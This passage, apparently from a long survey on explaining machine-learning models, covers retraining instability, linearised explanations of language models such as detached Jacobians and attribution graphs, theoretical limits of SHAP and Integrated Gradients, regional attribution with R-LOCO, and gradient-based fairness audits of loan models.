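Retraining a network can also change its predictions. Training starts from random weights and processes the examples in random order, so two networks trained on identical data usually differ. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, found that changing the starting weights or removing one training example can change both predictions and explanations. On the German Credit dataset, networks with similar accuracy had, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features in common.

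Kim and colleagues deal with this by fixing the *random seed*, the number that determines all the random choices. Both networks then start from the same weights, and the flipped labels are the only deliberate difference. Ilyas and Engstrom give the best defence of this approach. They argue that a rejected applicant wants to know about the particular model that rejected them, and with the seed fixed, that model's behaviour depends only on the data.

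But fixing the seed doesn't make training stable. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, kept every random choice the same and changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. The resulting networks varied nearly as much as networks trained with different random choices, which disagreed on about 11% of test images. Flipping a label disturbs training far more. It may change a prediction because the label carries relevant information, or merely because any disturbance would have changed the course of training. Ilyas and Engstrom accept that many standard training procedures are unstable in this way, and use modified procedures that respond smoothly to changes in the data.

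The random baseline gives a rough idea of how much this matters. On Bank, which has more than 18,000 training examples, flipping a single random label changed the prediction for 3 of the 200 people on the first attempt, while flipping the method's top-ranked label changed it for 4. Random labels are unlikely to be important this often, so some of these changes are probably noise. The 38 "existing" cases on German credit may include some noise too, since people close to the decision boundary had up to 267 retrainings in which their prediction could change by accident.

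Noise can't explain all the changes. If it did, the order in which the search tried labels wouldn't matter, and the method would find no more cases than random flips. It found more than twice as many on German credit and nearly three times as many on Adult. The rankings evidently help the search find labels with a real effect, but nobody can tell which of the individual cases are real.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, trained many networks with and without a given training example and used a statistical test to see whether its effect stood out from the variation between runs. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, with starting weights that varied between runs, the average p-value was 0.69, so the effect of a typical example was indistinguishable from noise. When the starting weights were fixed and only the order of the examples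 varied, the average was still 0.49. A minority of examples did have consistent effects. Flipping a label is a bigger change than removing an example, so the p-values for counterfactual datasets might be lower.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) defines a training example's influence by how it changes the distribution of networks that training could produce. Attribution researchers already commonly average over several retrainings, and *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) cites work that uses five or more for each version of the data.

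The same check would be easy to add here. After finding a counterfactual dataset, an auditor could train ten networks on the original labels and ten on the changed ones, all with new seeds. If all ten networks in the first group reject the applicant and all ten in the second accept, the labels matter. If six in the first group and five in the second reject the applicant, the labels probably made no difference and the applicant was close to the boundary anyway. New seeds are essential because the search stops as soon as a prediction changes, so it tends to select datasets that changed the prediction by chance. On German credit, one retraining takes about 0.16 seconds, so all twenty would take a little over three seconds.

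## Linear explanations of language models

Exact formulas and activation patterns both rely on hidden units that are either on or off. The transformers behind language models mostly use operations that change gradually, so a single linear formula usually doesn't hold across any region around an input. Researchers can still get a linear explanation by running the model on one text and holding the nonlinear parts fixed at the values they took.

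### Why a transformer is not linear in pieces

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, the token's *embedding*. A stack of layers updates these lists, and the model predicts the next token from the final version of the last list. Three kinds of operation in the layers are nonlinear:

- *Attention* moves information between tokens. For each token, it takes a weighted average of values from that token and earlier ones. The weights come from a *softmax*, a formula that turns scores into positive numbers adding up to 1, and the scores themselves depend on the input.
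- *Normalisation* divides each list of numbers by a measure of its overall size.
- *Gated activations* do the job of the ReLU. The simplest is *swish*, which multiplies *x* by sigmoid(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

A ReLU multiplies *x* by a switch that is either 0 or 1, and a small change in *x* normally leaves the switch unchanged. Swish multiplies *x* by a sigmoid, which changes whenever *x* does, so the slope of swish differs even between nearby points. The slopes of attention and normalisation also vary between nearby inputs.

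### Freezing the nonlinear parts

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, found a way to write a transformer's output as a linear function of its input embeddings. The idea is clearest in a later version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), which expresses each operation as *A*(*x*)·*x*. The input *x* gets multiplied by something that itself depends on *x*. Golden runs the model on a particular text *x*\*, keeps the value *A*(*x*\*) from that run and treats it as a constant:

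| Operation | Original | Frozen at $x^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | $x / \sqrt{\text{var}(x)}$ | $x / \sqrt{\text{var}(x^*)}$ |
| Swish | $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x)$ | $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x^*)$ |
| SwiGLU | $\text{swish}(Wx) \otimes Zx$ | $\text{swish}(Wx^*) \otimes Zx$ |
| Attention | $\text{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})\, W_V x$ | $\text{softmax}(Q^*K^{*\top}/\sqrt{d})\, W_V x$ |

SwiGLU, the activation in Llama 3 models, computes two weighted sums of the input, applies swish to one of them and multiplies the results element by element (⊗). Golden freezes the swish term, called the gate, and lets the other vary with the input. In attention, *Q* and *K* determine how much each token draws on the others, and $W_V x$ contains the values to average. Golden freezes the softmax weights, so the average becomes a weighted sum with fixed weights.

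Everything else in these models is matrix multiplication and addition. Many open-weight models also have no biases, so the constant that causes trouble in ReLU networks never appears. At *x*\* every frozen operation gives the same result as the original, so each layer passes on the same numbers as before and the final output *y*\* is unchanged. The linear steps combine into one, so that output is a sum of matrices times embeddings:

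$$y^* = \sum_{i} J_i^+(x^*)\, x_i^*$$

Each token *i* has its own matrix $J_i^+$. Golden calls the set of these matrices the *detached Jacobian*, after the software command that makes the gradient calculation treat a quantity as a constant.

The ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce the output in this way. For example, the lists (1, −1) and (2, −2) have variances of 1 and 4, and both normalise to (1, −1). Because scaling the input does not change the output, the slope in that direction is zero and the ordinary Jacobian times the input is (0, 0). The version frozen at (1, −1) divides by 1, so it gives the correct output of (1, −1) for that list but the wrong output of (2, −2) for the second.

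Golden tested the method on the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". The error was about one part in a million at 32-bit precision and one in a thousand at 16-bit. The later version used 64-bit precision and reduced the error below one part in ten trillion, so the error comes only from rounding. The models came from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2 families, and the largest was a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. An embedding in Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 numbers, so each token's matrix has more than nine million entries. Computing the matrices for eight tokens takes about ten seconds.

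A linear map can easily achieve this accuracy at a single input. If a function outputs 6 at the input 2, "multiply by 3" reproduces that output exactly, whatever the function does elsewhere. Likewise, for any single input and output, infinitely many matrices turn one into the other. The detached Jacobian deserves more attention than the rest because it follows the model's own steps, which the tiny error doesn't show.

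### Matrices with very few directions

Golden then asks what the matrices look like. A *singular value decomposition* splits a matrix into separate channels, each of which reads one direction in the input, writes one direction in the output and has a strength $S_i$. The *stable rank* measures roughly how many channels matter:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i S_i^2}{S_{\max}^2}$$

For example, strengths of 10, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.02. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. The method does not force the matrices to be this simple, so the low stable rank reflects the models themselves, though each matrix applies to only one input.

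Many of the output directions correspond to recognisable words. For the bridge prompt, the strongest channels in Qwen 3 14B gave words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit" from about layer 25 onwards. The predicted word, "only", became prominent in later layers. For the phrase "The broken", one of Qwen's weaker channels gave the Chinese words for bicycle, vase, necklace and window.

Golden also used the matrices for steering, to check that they capture meaning. Golden computed a matrix from "The Golden Gate" at a middle layer, applied it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and mixed the result into the model's activations. Qwen 3 8B, given "Here is a painting of the", then described a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. Gemma 3 12B, given a sentence about visiting New York, came up with a Broadway show named after the bridge. The published table has only three such examples. A matrix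 with a stable rank near 1 also maps most inputs to nearly the same direction, so this method may differ little from earlier steering methods, which add a fixed vector for the concept.

### Reproducing an output is not predicting a change

A single swish unit at *x* = 1 shows what freezing gives up. The sigmoid of 1 is 0.731, so the unit outputs 0.731 and the frozen slope is also 0.731. The true derivative includes the effect of *x* on the sigmoid:

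$$\text{sigmoid}(x) + x\,\text{sigmoid}(x)\,(1 - \text{sigmoid}(x)) = 0.731 + 0.197 = 0.928$$

| | Slope × input at *x* = 1 | Change if *x* rises to 1.1 | Change if *x* falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen slope, 0.731 | 0.731 | +0.073 | −0.731 |
| True derivative, 0.928 | 0.928 | +0.093 | −0.928 |
| Actual swish | 0.731 (its output) | +0.094 | −0.731 |

The frozen slope reproduces the output but underestimates the effect of a small change in *x* by more than a fifth, while the derivative predicts that effect well but gets the output wrong. At *x* = −2, the frozen slope is 0.119 and the derivative is −0.091, so a small increase in *x* lowers the output even though the frozen slope is positive. In a ReLU unit the two are equal except at zero, which is why the coefficients of an exact local formula can both reproduce the output and predict the effect of small changes within a linear region.

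In the last column, the frozen slope gives the exact effect of removing the input, because swish is zero at zero and the frozen line meets the swish curve both there and at the current input *x*. For one unit, multiplying the frozen slope by *x* therefore gives the integrated gradient with a baseline of zero. The two generally differ in a network with many units.

The choice of what to freeze also matters for gates. Suppose a gate has the value 2 and the other half of the unit has the value 5, so the unit outputs 10. Golden's rule gives the gate a coefficient of 0 and the other half a coefficient of 2. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) splits the credit equally, which gives coefficients of 2.5 and 1. Both reproduce the output of 10, but raising the gate by 1 adds 5 to the output, and Golden's rule predicts no change. If a word in a loan application affected the score only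 by opening or closing gates, the detached Jacobian would wrongly make the word appear irrelevant.

Golden states that the equivalence holds only at the one input. A short distance away, the detached Jacobian will be "extremely different", so the model is pointwise linear rather than piecewise linear. Golden adds that this matters less for language models because their inputs are always whole tokens. But the smallest possible edit to a text therefore replaces an entire token, and predicting the effect of such an edit requires a linear model that works over a fairly long distance. Golden's experiments cover reproduction, decoding and steering, but do not measure how well the matrices predict the effect of an edit.

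*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard for faithfulness. An attribution's scores must predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained to handle inputs altered in that way. An explanation can reproduce the model's output without meeting either condition.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic use the same kind of freezing to explain a model's intermediate steps. They freeze the attention weights and the normalisation denominators, which leaves the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks of hidden units between attention steps, as the remaining nonlinear parts. They train a substitute for the MLPs, called a *cross-layer transcoder*, instead of freezing the MLPs' gates. The transcoder's units, called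 *features*, are off most of the time and often correspond to something a person can name, such as "the word digital" or "a sum ending in 5".

The best version of the substitute, running on its own in place of the MLPs of an 18-layer research model, produced the same next token as the original model on about half of a varied set of prompts. To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct for the substitute's error by adding a constant, which makes the output match the original model's exactly on that prompt.

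Between one feature and the next there is now only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so direct effects are linear. The effect of a source feature *s* on a target feature *t* is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much each unit of it adds to the target's input, over all the routes through the frozen attention. This is a coefficient times an input, as in the loan score, except that the inputs are learned features. An *attribution graph* draws the features and tokens as nodes and these effects as arrows. A target still switches on only if its total input passes a threshold, so effects that run through several features need not be linear. Even short prompts can produce millions of arrows, and the software keeps only those that matter most for the output.

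For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows some features computing the last digit while others estimate the size of the answer. Ameisen and colleagues tested this in the model itself by setting the features for a number ending in 6 to the negative of their usual value. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed, as the graph implies.

Broader tests on 20 prompts switched off every feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence that the graph predicts. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, was 0.72. This is good evidence that the graphs identify the features that matter, but the comparison ignores whether an effect is positive or negative. The experiments also hold attention at its original values in the real model, so they can't detect errors that come from freezing it.

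Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that with attention frozen, direct effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed". Indirect effects, from one feature through a second to a third, are therefore a better test of the graph's predictions. In a more demanding experiment, they perturbed the original model and the frozen substitute in the same way and compared the results. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The errors then compounded from layer to layer, and were worse for the size of the changes than for their direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation is the cause. This would fit the example of (2, −2), where the real denominator grows with the input while the frozen one stays fixed.

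Freezing attention also removes the explanation of why the model attends to particular tokens. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to it because "Aunt" came just before it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph links the answer B to the token after "(B)" but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say the graphs are essentially useless in many such cases. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a way to explain the attention weights through interactions between features and add these explanations to the graphs.

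### How well linear models predict larger changes

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues provide the best evidence on how well frozen coefficients predict a change. They used prompts in which one person gives something to another, such as "Then, Ann and Tom went to the park. Ann gave a ball to", and paired each with a version that had the two names swapped. They used *activation patching*, which inserts one component's output from the paired prompt's run into the original run, and measured how much the model's preference between the names changed. This gives the true effect but needs a separate run for each component. A linear model estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each component's output by a coefficient.

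One study compared ordinary gradients with coefficients from a mostly frozen network. It treated normalisation, activations and attention much as Golden's method does, and applied the equal split only to models with gates. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, which has no such gates, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for ordinary gradients and 0.956 for the frozen coefficients. The frozen coefficients did better on all eight models tested, though the improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

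The frozen coefficients seemed to predict worse than the gradient in the swish example, but they predict far better here. This is probably because swapping names is a large change, while an ordinary gradient describes only tiny ones and tends to be noisy in deep networks. Which of the two predicts better therefore depends on the size of the change. However, the test covers only one task, with 100 pairs of prompts from three templates, and it changes internal components, not the words of the input. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the predicted sizes are right, because doubling every prediction would leave the correlation the same.

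Work from 2026 has mostly measured ordinary Jacobians, often for one layer at a time. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports an error of about 5% in predicting a layer's response to disturbances less than a tenth the size of a reference activation. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) finds that a few directions dominate a layer's Jacobians and are largely the same across unrelated inputs. Single layers therefore seem much better behaved than the whole-model matrices that Golden describes, perhaps because small departures from linearity accumulate over dozens of layers. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that a Jacobian is usable over a shorter distance where the model curves sharply, so an error measured at one point may not apply at another.

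*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) also uses the ordinary Jacobian to attribute predictions to words. It scores each token by how strongly a small change in its embedding would affect a chosen aspect of the output, such as the model's confidence. Unlike Golden's matrices, these scores include the token's effect on attention. They don't add up to the output, and they have the same limitation of measuring small changes when real edits replace whole tokens.

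Another option is to average the Jacobian over many texts, much as SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of one input. The *Jacobian lens*, a recent tool for translating a model's internal activations into words, uses a Jacobian averaged over tokens. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) compares it with exact local Jacobians in three model families and suggests that details of the particular context add noise to the local ones. This noise is a nuisance when studying the model in general, but those details may be what someone asking about a single prompt needs. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) warns that the main directions and strengths of an averaged Jacobian can be very different from those of the individual Jacobians. It also notes that Stein's lemma, which equates average slopes with regression coefficients for Gaussian inputs, does not strictly apply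 here, because a few activations in a transformer are orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

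## The case that local attributions do not reveal how a model behaves

An explanation can be exact, stable and quick to compute and still mislead someone who uses it to predict how the model will respond to a change in its input. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that scores from Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two of the most popular attribution methods, can be no better than random guessing for this purpose. Their proof, posted in 2022 and published in PNAS in 2024, relies on the fact that the scores sum to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, which is usually considered a strength of both methods.

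### Scores that add up

For a person with input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the score that Integrated Gradients gives to feature $j$ is

$$IG_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)\,dt$$

As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the point where we take the slope moves from the baseline to the person. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a black image as the baseline for pictures. SHAP usually compares the person with a set of reference people, and Integrated Gradients can do the same by averaging its scores over several baselines.

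Both methods are *complete*, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the person's output and the average output over the references:

$$\sum_j \phi_j(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,f(X')$$

(The full-gradient paper uses the same word more loosely, for scores that let one recover the output.) Both methods are also *linear*. If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

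These demands look sensible. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that a score's size and sign have meaning because of completeness. According to Sarpong and Commey, several lists of axioms single out Integrated Gradients, although each list assumes the straight path.

Now suppose a model adds up a separate function for each feature, so that $f(x) = \sum_j g_j(x_j)$. For such a model, both methods give

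$$\phi_j = g_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\,g_j(X'_j)$$

The score depends on the height of $g_j$ at the person's value and on its average height over the references. An applicant who wants to know whether a raise would help needs the slope of $g_j$ at their value, which the score does not use.

### Same score, different behaviour

Here are three made-up loan models in which income $x$, in units of $10,000, enters separately from the other inputs. The baseline income is zero, and the applicant earns $40,000.

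| Model | Effect of income on the output | Value at $x$ = 4 | Score for income | Effect of another $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x$ | 4 | 4 | +1 |
| B | $2x - 4\max(0, x-3)$ | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| C | $\tfrac{4}{3}x - \tfrac{4}{3}\max(0, x-3)$ | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A ReLU network can represent any of these with at most two hidden units. More income helps only in model A, though most people would take an attribution score of 4 to mean that it helps. A score of zero can also mislead. If the effect of income were $2x - 4\max(0, x-2)$, it would rise to 4 at $x$ = 2 and fall back to 0 at $x$ = 4. Income would then score zero, even though another $10,000 would lower the model's output by two points.

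Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this by treating the user as someone who runs a test. The user sees the scores and answers a yes-or-no question about the model near the person, such as whether the output rises over the next $10,000 of income. *Sensitivity* is the lowest chance of a yes among all the models for which yes is correct. *Specificity* is the lowest chance of a no among all the models for which no is correct. If the method is complete and linear, and the class of possible models is rich enough, then however the user interprets the scores,

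$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1$$

In the worst case, looking at the scores does not help, because someone who ignores them and says yes 90% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.1, which already add up to 1.

A class of models is rich enough if they can behave either way near the person and still vary freely elsewhere. Piecewise linear functions with a few pieces meet this condition, and Bilodeau and colleagues point out that neural networks easily do too. Linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere.

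The proof works like the table. It starts with two models that give the same output for this person, only one of which has the behaviour. It then changes one of them, outside the neighbourhood that the question is about, until its average output over the references equals the other's. The two models now have the same scores, so the user has to give the same answer for both. This requires some references to lie outside the neighbourhood, as they normally do when the question concerns a modest change to one applicant.

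### From the theorem to practical tasks

The theorem applies to recourse and to the search for spurious features, as well as to local behaviour in general. Telling model A from model B is a recourse problem, because the applicant needs to know in which direction to change the feature. Telling A from C is like checking for a spurious feature, because a developer checking that a network ignores a watermark has to distinguish a flat response from a sloping one.

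The worst model in a class may be nothing like the ones that training produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets. They compared how often each method detected the behaviour in question with how often it raised a false alarm. Integrated Gradients and SHAP often did little better than guessing, which is probably more worrying for practitioners than the theorem.

The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. In the three loan models, the gradients at $x$ = 4 are 1, −2 and 0, all of which are correct. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore treat the gradient as an exception, but the exception covers only small changes. The theorem doesn't cover SmoothGrad or LIME either, because they aren't complete, but that isn't evidence that they work.

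They advise deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model about it. To find out whether a raise would help, one can change the income, run the model again and compare the outputs. If several features may change together, one can try many random changes of the relevant kind and record how often the output improves. They estimate that this takes about 20,000 queries in one case, which is only four times the 5,000 altered copies that LIME's inventors used for a prediction, and the answer is much easier to interpret. But somebody has to formulate the question first, and people often turn to attributions because they don't yet know what to ask. The theorem is less of a problem for a developer who is looking for ideas about what might be wrong with a model.

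### What an explanation rules out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend the criticism to gradients. They ask what a person learns from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. To answer this, they compare all the models in some class that give the person the same prediction with the subset that would also give the same explanation. The explanation is *uninformative* if, for any finite number of other people picked at random, the subset can still produce every combination of predictions that the full collection could.

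By this standard, a gradient is uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions. Limiting how steep the functions may be doesn't help, because a function can have any permitted slope at one point and change slope immediately afterwards. Günther and colleagues illustrate this with functions that are linear except for tiny wiggles. A straight line would describe such a function almost perfectly, but the gradient at a given point may reflect only the wiggle.

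Averaging over a neighbourhood makes the explanation much less sensitive to the wiggle in this example. The regression formula for SmoothGrad implies that a wiggle of height ε changes a coefficient by at most about 0.8ε/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so the wiggle has little effect unless the noise is very narrow. This part of the argument therefore counts against using the gradient at a single point, but only weakly against averaging over a neighbourhood.

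SHAP uses much more of the input space than a gradient does, but it is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. A person's SHAP scores depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with that person. A deep enough tree can assign any outputs to a finite number of other people without changing the outputs for those inputs. According to Günther and colleagues, the negative results also hold if the user gets any finite number of explanations instead of one.

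### Credit for features the model did not use

Critics of these theorems can object that they allow the model to be as awkward as necessary. Amoukou and Brunel find trouble in a very ordinary one. It has six independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \leq 0 \\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0 \end{cases}$$

For a person whose sixth feature is negative, only the first two features enter the sum. Here are the exact Shapley values for one such person, whose output is 0.3:

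| Feature | Value | Role for this person | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | In the sum | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.1 | In the sum | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.8 | None | 0.2 |
| 4 | −0.4 | None | −0.1 |
| 5 | 0.3 | None | 0 |
| 6 | −0.5 | Selects the rule | −0.025 |

The average output is zero, so completeness requires the scores to add up to 0.3, and they do. But feature 3 gets the highest score, even though no other value of that feature would change this person's output.

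This happens because a Shapley value averages over every order of revealing the person's features. In half of the orders, feature 3 comes before feature 6, so feature 6 is still random when feature 3 is revealed. Half of feature 6's possible values select the rule that uses feature 3. Feature 3's score is therefore ½ × ½ × 0.8 = 0.2.

Amoukou and Brunel prove a formula for any model that is linear on each of several box-shaped regions, provided the features are independent. A region is box-shaped if every border is a limit on a single feature, such as $x_6 = 0$. For a feature $l$ that plays no part in the borders, the formula reduces to

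$$\phi_l = \big(x_l - \mathbb{E}[X_l]\big) \sum_k q_k\, a_{l,k}$$

Here $a_{l,k}$ is the feature's coefficient in region $k$. The weights $q_k$ add up to 1, and each is the average chance of landing in region $k$ if we keep a random selection of the person's features and draw the rest from the population. In the example, the person's own region has a weight of ¾ and the other region has a weight of ¼. A Shapley value multiplies the person's distance from the average by a weighted average of the coefficients from all regions, and in a model with thousands of regions, the person's own region may have very little weight.

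The theorem is slightly weaker than its wording suggests. Amoukou and Brunel write that a feature can get credit even if it is irrelevant both locally and globally, but they use "globally irrelevant" to mean only that the feature defines no borders. A feature whose coefficient is also zero in every region gets exactly zero credit, as feature 5 does. They report a similar problem with LIME, which gave weight to features that the model didn't use for the people concerned.

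### Slanted borders

ReLU networks don't quite fit the theorem, since their borders usually run at an angle and their output never jumps. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, show that slanted borders make matters worse. They worked at the lender Discover Financial Services and mainly studied decision trees, whose regions are boxes. With box-shaped regions, a piecewise linear model has piecewise linear Shapley values. For contrast they took a single ReLU, $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. If both features are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formula for the Shapley value of $x_1$ becomes

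$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\max(0, x_1 - x_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}x_1^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{6}\right]$$

The squares mean that the score curves even inside a region where the network is exactly linear. For example, if we hold $x_2$ at 0.8, the unit is off for every $x_1$ below 0.8 and the output is constant:

| $x_1$ | Output | Shapley value of $x_1$ | Shapley value of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
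| 0 | 0 | −0.093 | −0.073 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.053 | −0.113 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.029 | −0.196 |

The score of $x_1$ changes sign while the output stays the same. The people in the first and last rows have the same output, gradient and linear formula, but an auditor who compared the two rows might conclude that the model treats these people differently.

Filom and colleagues also describe the opposite failure in the widely used "path-dependent" version of TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for decision trees. They built two trees that compute the same function, yet the algorithm ranks the features differently for the two trees on a noticeable share of inputs. The path-dependent shortcut causes this difference, since ordinary Shapley values with randomly drawn reference people are identical for both trees.

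### Explaining a region instead of a person

Amoukou and Brunel's alternative, R-LOCO, assigns scores to groups of people. It builds on LOCO (leave out covariates), which measures how much worse a model predicts without a given feature. It has four steps:

1. Train one model on all the features, and another without each feature in turn.
2. For every person, record how much the prediction worsens when each feature is missing.
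3. Group people for whom the same features matter, whether or not their inputs are similar.
4. Average the scores within each group and give every member the result. A new person gets the scores of the nearest group.

If a group lies entirely inside one region, the scores of features that define no borders depend only on that region's coefficients. If a few members come from other regions, the error grows with their share of the group.

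The main test used three artificial models for which the right answer is known. One was the model above, another added squares and square roots, and the third used products of features. The table gives the share of truly relevant features among each method's top choices, averaged over 50 runs:

| Method | Sums | Squares and roots | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO with the true groups | 100% | 100% | 94% |
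| LOCO, same scores for everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |

R-LOCO clearly does well, but the 41% for Shapley values is hard to reconcile with Amoukou and Brunel's formula. In this model, features in the active sum have a weight of ¾ and those in the other sum ¼. If we set feature 6 aside, as Amoukou and Brunel do when they list the relevant features, exact Shapley values should get about 80% of the top two places right. The true gap is probably much smaller than in the table. The artificial models also suit R-LOCO, since each consists of a few large groups that follow different rules.

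On real data, nobody knows which features matter, so Amoukou and Brunel set the highest-scoring features to zero and measured how much the model's error grew. R-LOCO beat every other method on a diabetes dataset. On California house prices, it was best at finding the three most important features, but another regional method did slightly better on the features after those.

R-LOCO needs only a record of inputs and predictions, without querying the model, so it could be useful to an auditor with limited access. It would be less useful to an applicant, because its scores measure the accuracy lost when a feature is left out and don't show whether to raise or lower that feature. Amoukou and Brunel give an example in which this lack of direction also makes the grouping fail. If the output is $x_2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2$ when it is negative, $x_2$ has opposite effects in the two groups,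 but leaving it out reduces accuracy equally in both, so R-LOCO can't separate them. They suggest adding signed errors to the scores before grouping.

### How much of the criticism holds

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the critics have tested them for a purpose they were never designed for. A Shapley value describes how the model's output for a person departs from an average, and completeness is the right property for that purpose. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* uses Shapley values to explain predicted risks during operations, and cites completeness as an advantage because it keeps the scores on roughly the same scale as the model's output. Günther and colleagues agree that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, SHAP correctly recovers how far each function departs from its average.

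This reply works for the three loan models. The applicant's income does account for four points compared with someone who has no income, but it would be a mistake to conclude that a raise would add more. Such comparisons are useful to lenders because, as Filom and colleagues explain, US law requires them to tell declined applicants the main factors behind the decision. "Your debt is much higher than other applicants' debt" may be a good factor to report, but it doesn't tell the applicant what to change.

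The reply is less convincing for the six-feature model. The person's score for feature 3 comes entirely from imaginary people who share that feature but fall under the other rule. The score is correct as a description of a population, but if a lender listed feature 3 as the main factor in a decision, the applicant could fairly complain that the model had not used it.

A second reply is that a worst-case theorem doesn't show how often trained models fail. Training doesn't optimize for functions that fool an attribution method, though a dishonest company might. Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer this objection with experiments on eight datasets and a further result in which the scores have the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. That figure depends on the setting they assume, and eight datasets can't establish how common the problem is among the models that banks and hospitals use.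 But the experiments show that the problem isn't confined to contrived functions, so anyone who infers a model's behaviour from the scores should have to show that the inference is justified.

Some knowledge of the model can restore part of the value of local attributions. In the framework of Günther and colleagues, SHAP becomes informative for trees of limited depth, and gradients for functions whose slope can't change too quickly. They count an explanation as informative if it restricts the model's behaviour in even a tiny neighbourhood, which is a weak requirement. Still, a lender who has checked that the output never falls as income rises can rule out model B, and the applicant then knows that a raise won't hurt. The check doesn't rule out model C, in which a raise has no effect.

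For gradients, it is enough to know that the slope is stable around the person in question. In a ReLU network, one can tell this from the distance to the nearest border, which Barua and colleagues use as a safety margin. A lender could report this distance along with the gradient.

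## The case for auditing fairness with gradients

A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, but computing one takes little more time than making the prediction, so a lender could compute one for every applicant. Fairness audits usually take place before a company starts using a model, on test data that may not resemble the people the company later uses it to assess. Several researchers therefore propose that the company check each decision by measuring how steeply the prediction changes with a protected attribute, or with features related to it, and treat a steep slope as a warning.

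### The slope along the protected attribute

Maughan and Near (2020), in *Towards a Measure of Individual Fairness for Deep Learning*, proposed the simplest version. For a network *f* whose inputs *x* include a protected attribute *a*, they define *prediction sensitivity* as

$$\left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial a}\right|$$

In one experiment, a network with two hidden layers learned from the Adult census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. It predicted a high income for women about half as often as for men. A simulated fairness monitor then discarded every prediction whose sensitivity to sex exceeded a threshold. The lower the threshold, the closer the rates of high-income predictions for men and women were among the predictions that remained.

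This improvement may have little to do with discrimination. If *z* is the score before the S-shaped curve that turns it into a probability *p*, the slope of the probability is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial a} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial a}$$

If the slope of *z* with respect to sex is 1 for everybody, the sensitivity of the probability is 0.25 for a person at 50% and only 0.01 for a person at 99%. A monitor that uses probabilities therefore tends to discard uncertain predictions, and that alone could change how the two groups compare. An auditor can avoid this by using the slope of *z* instead.

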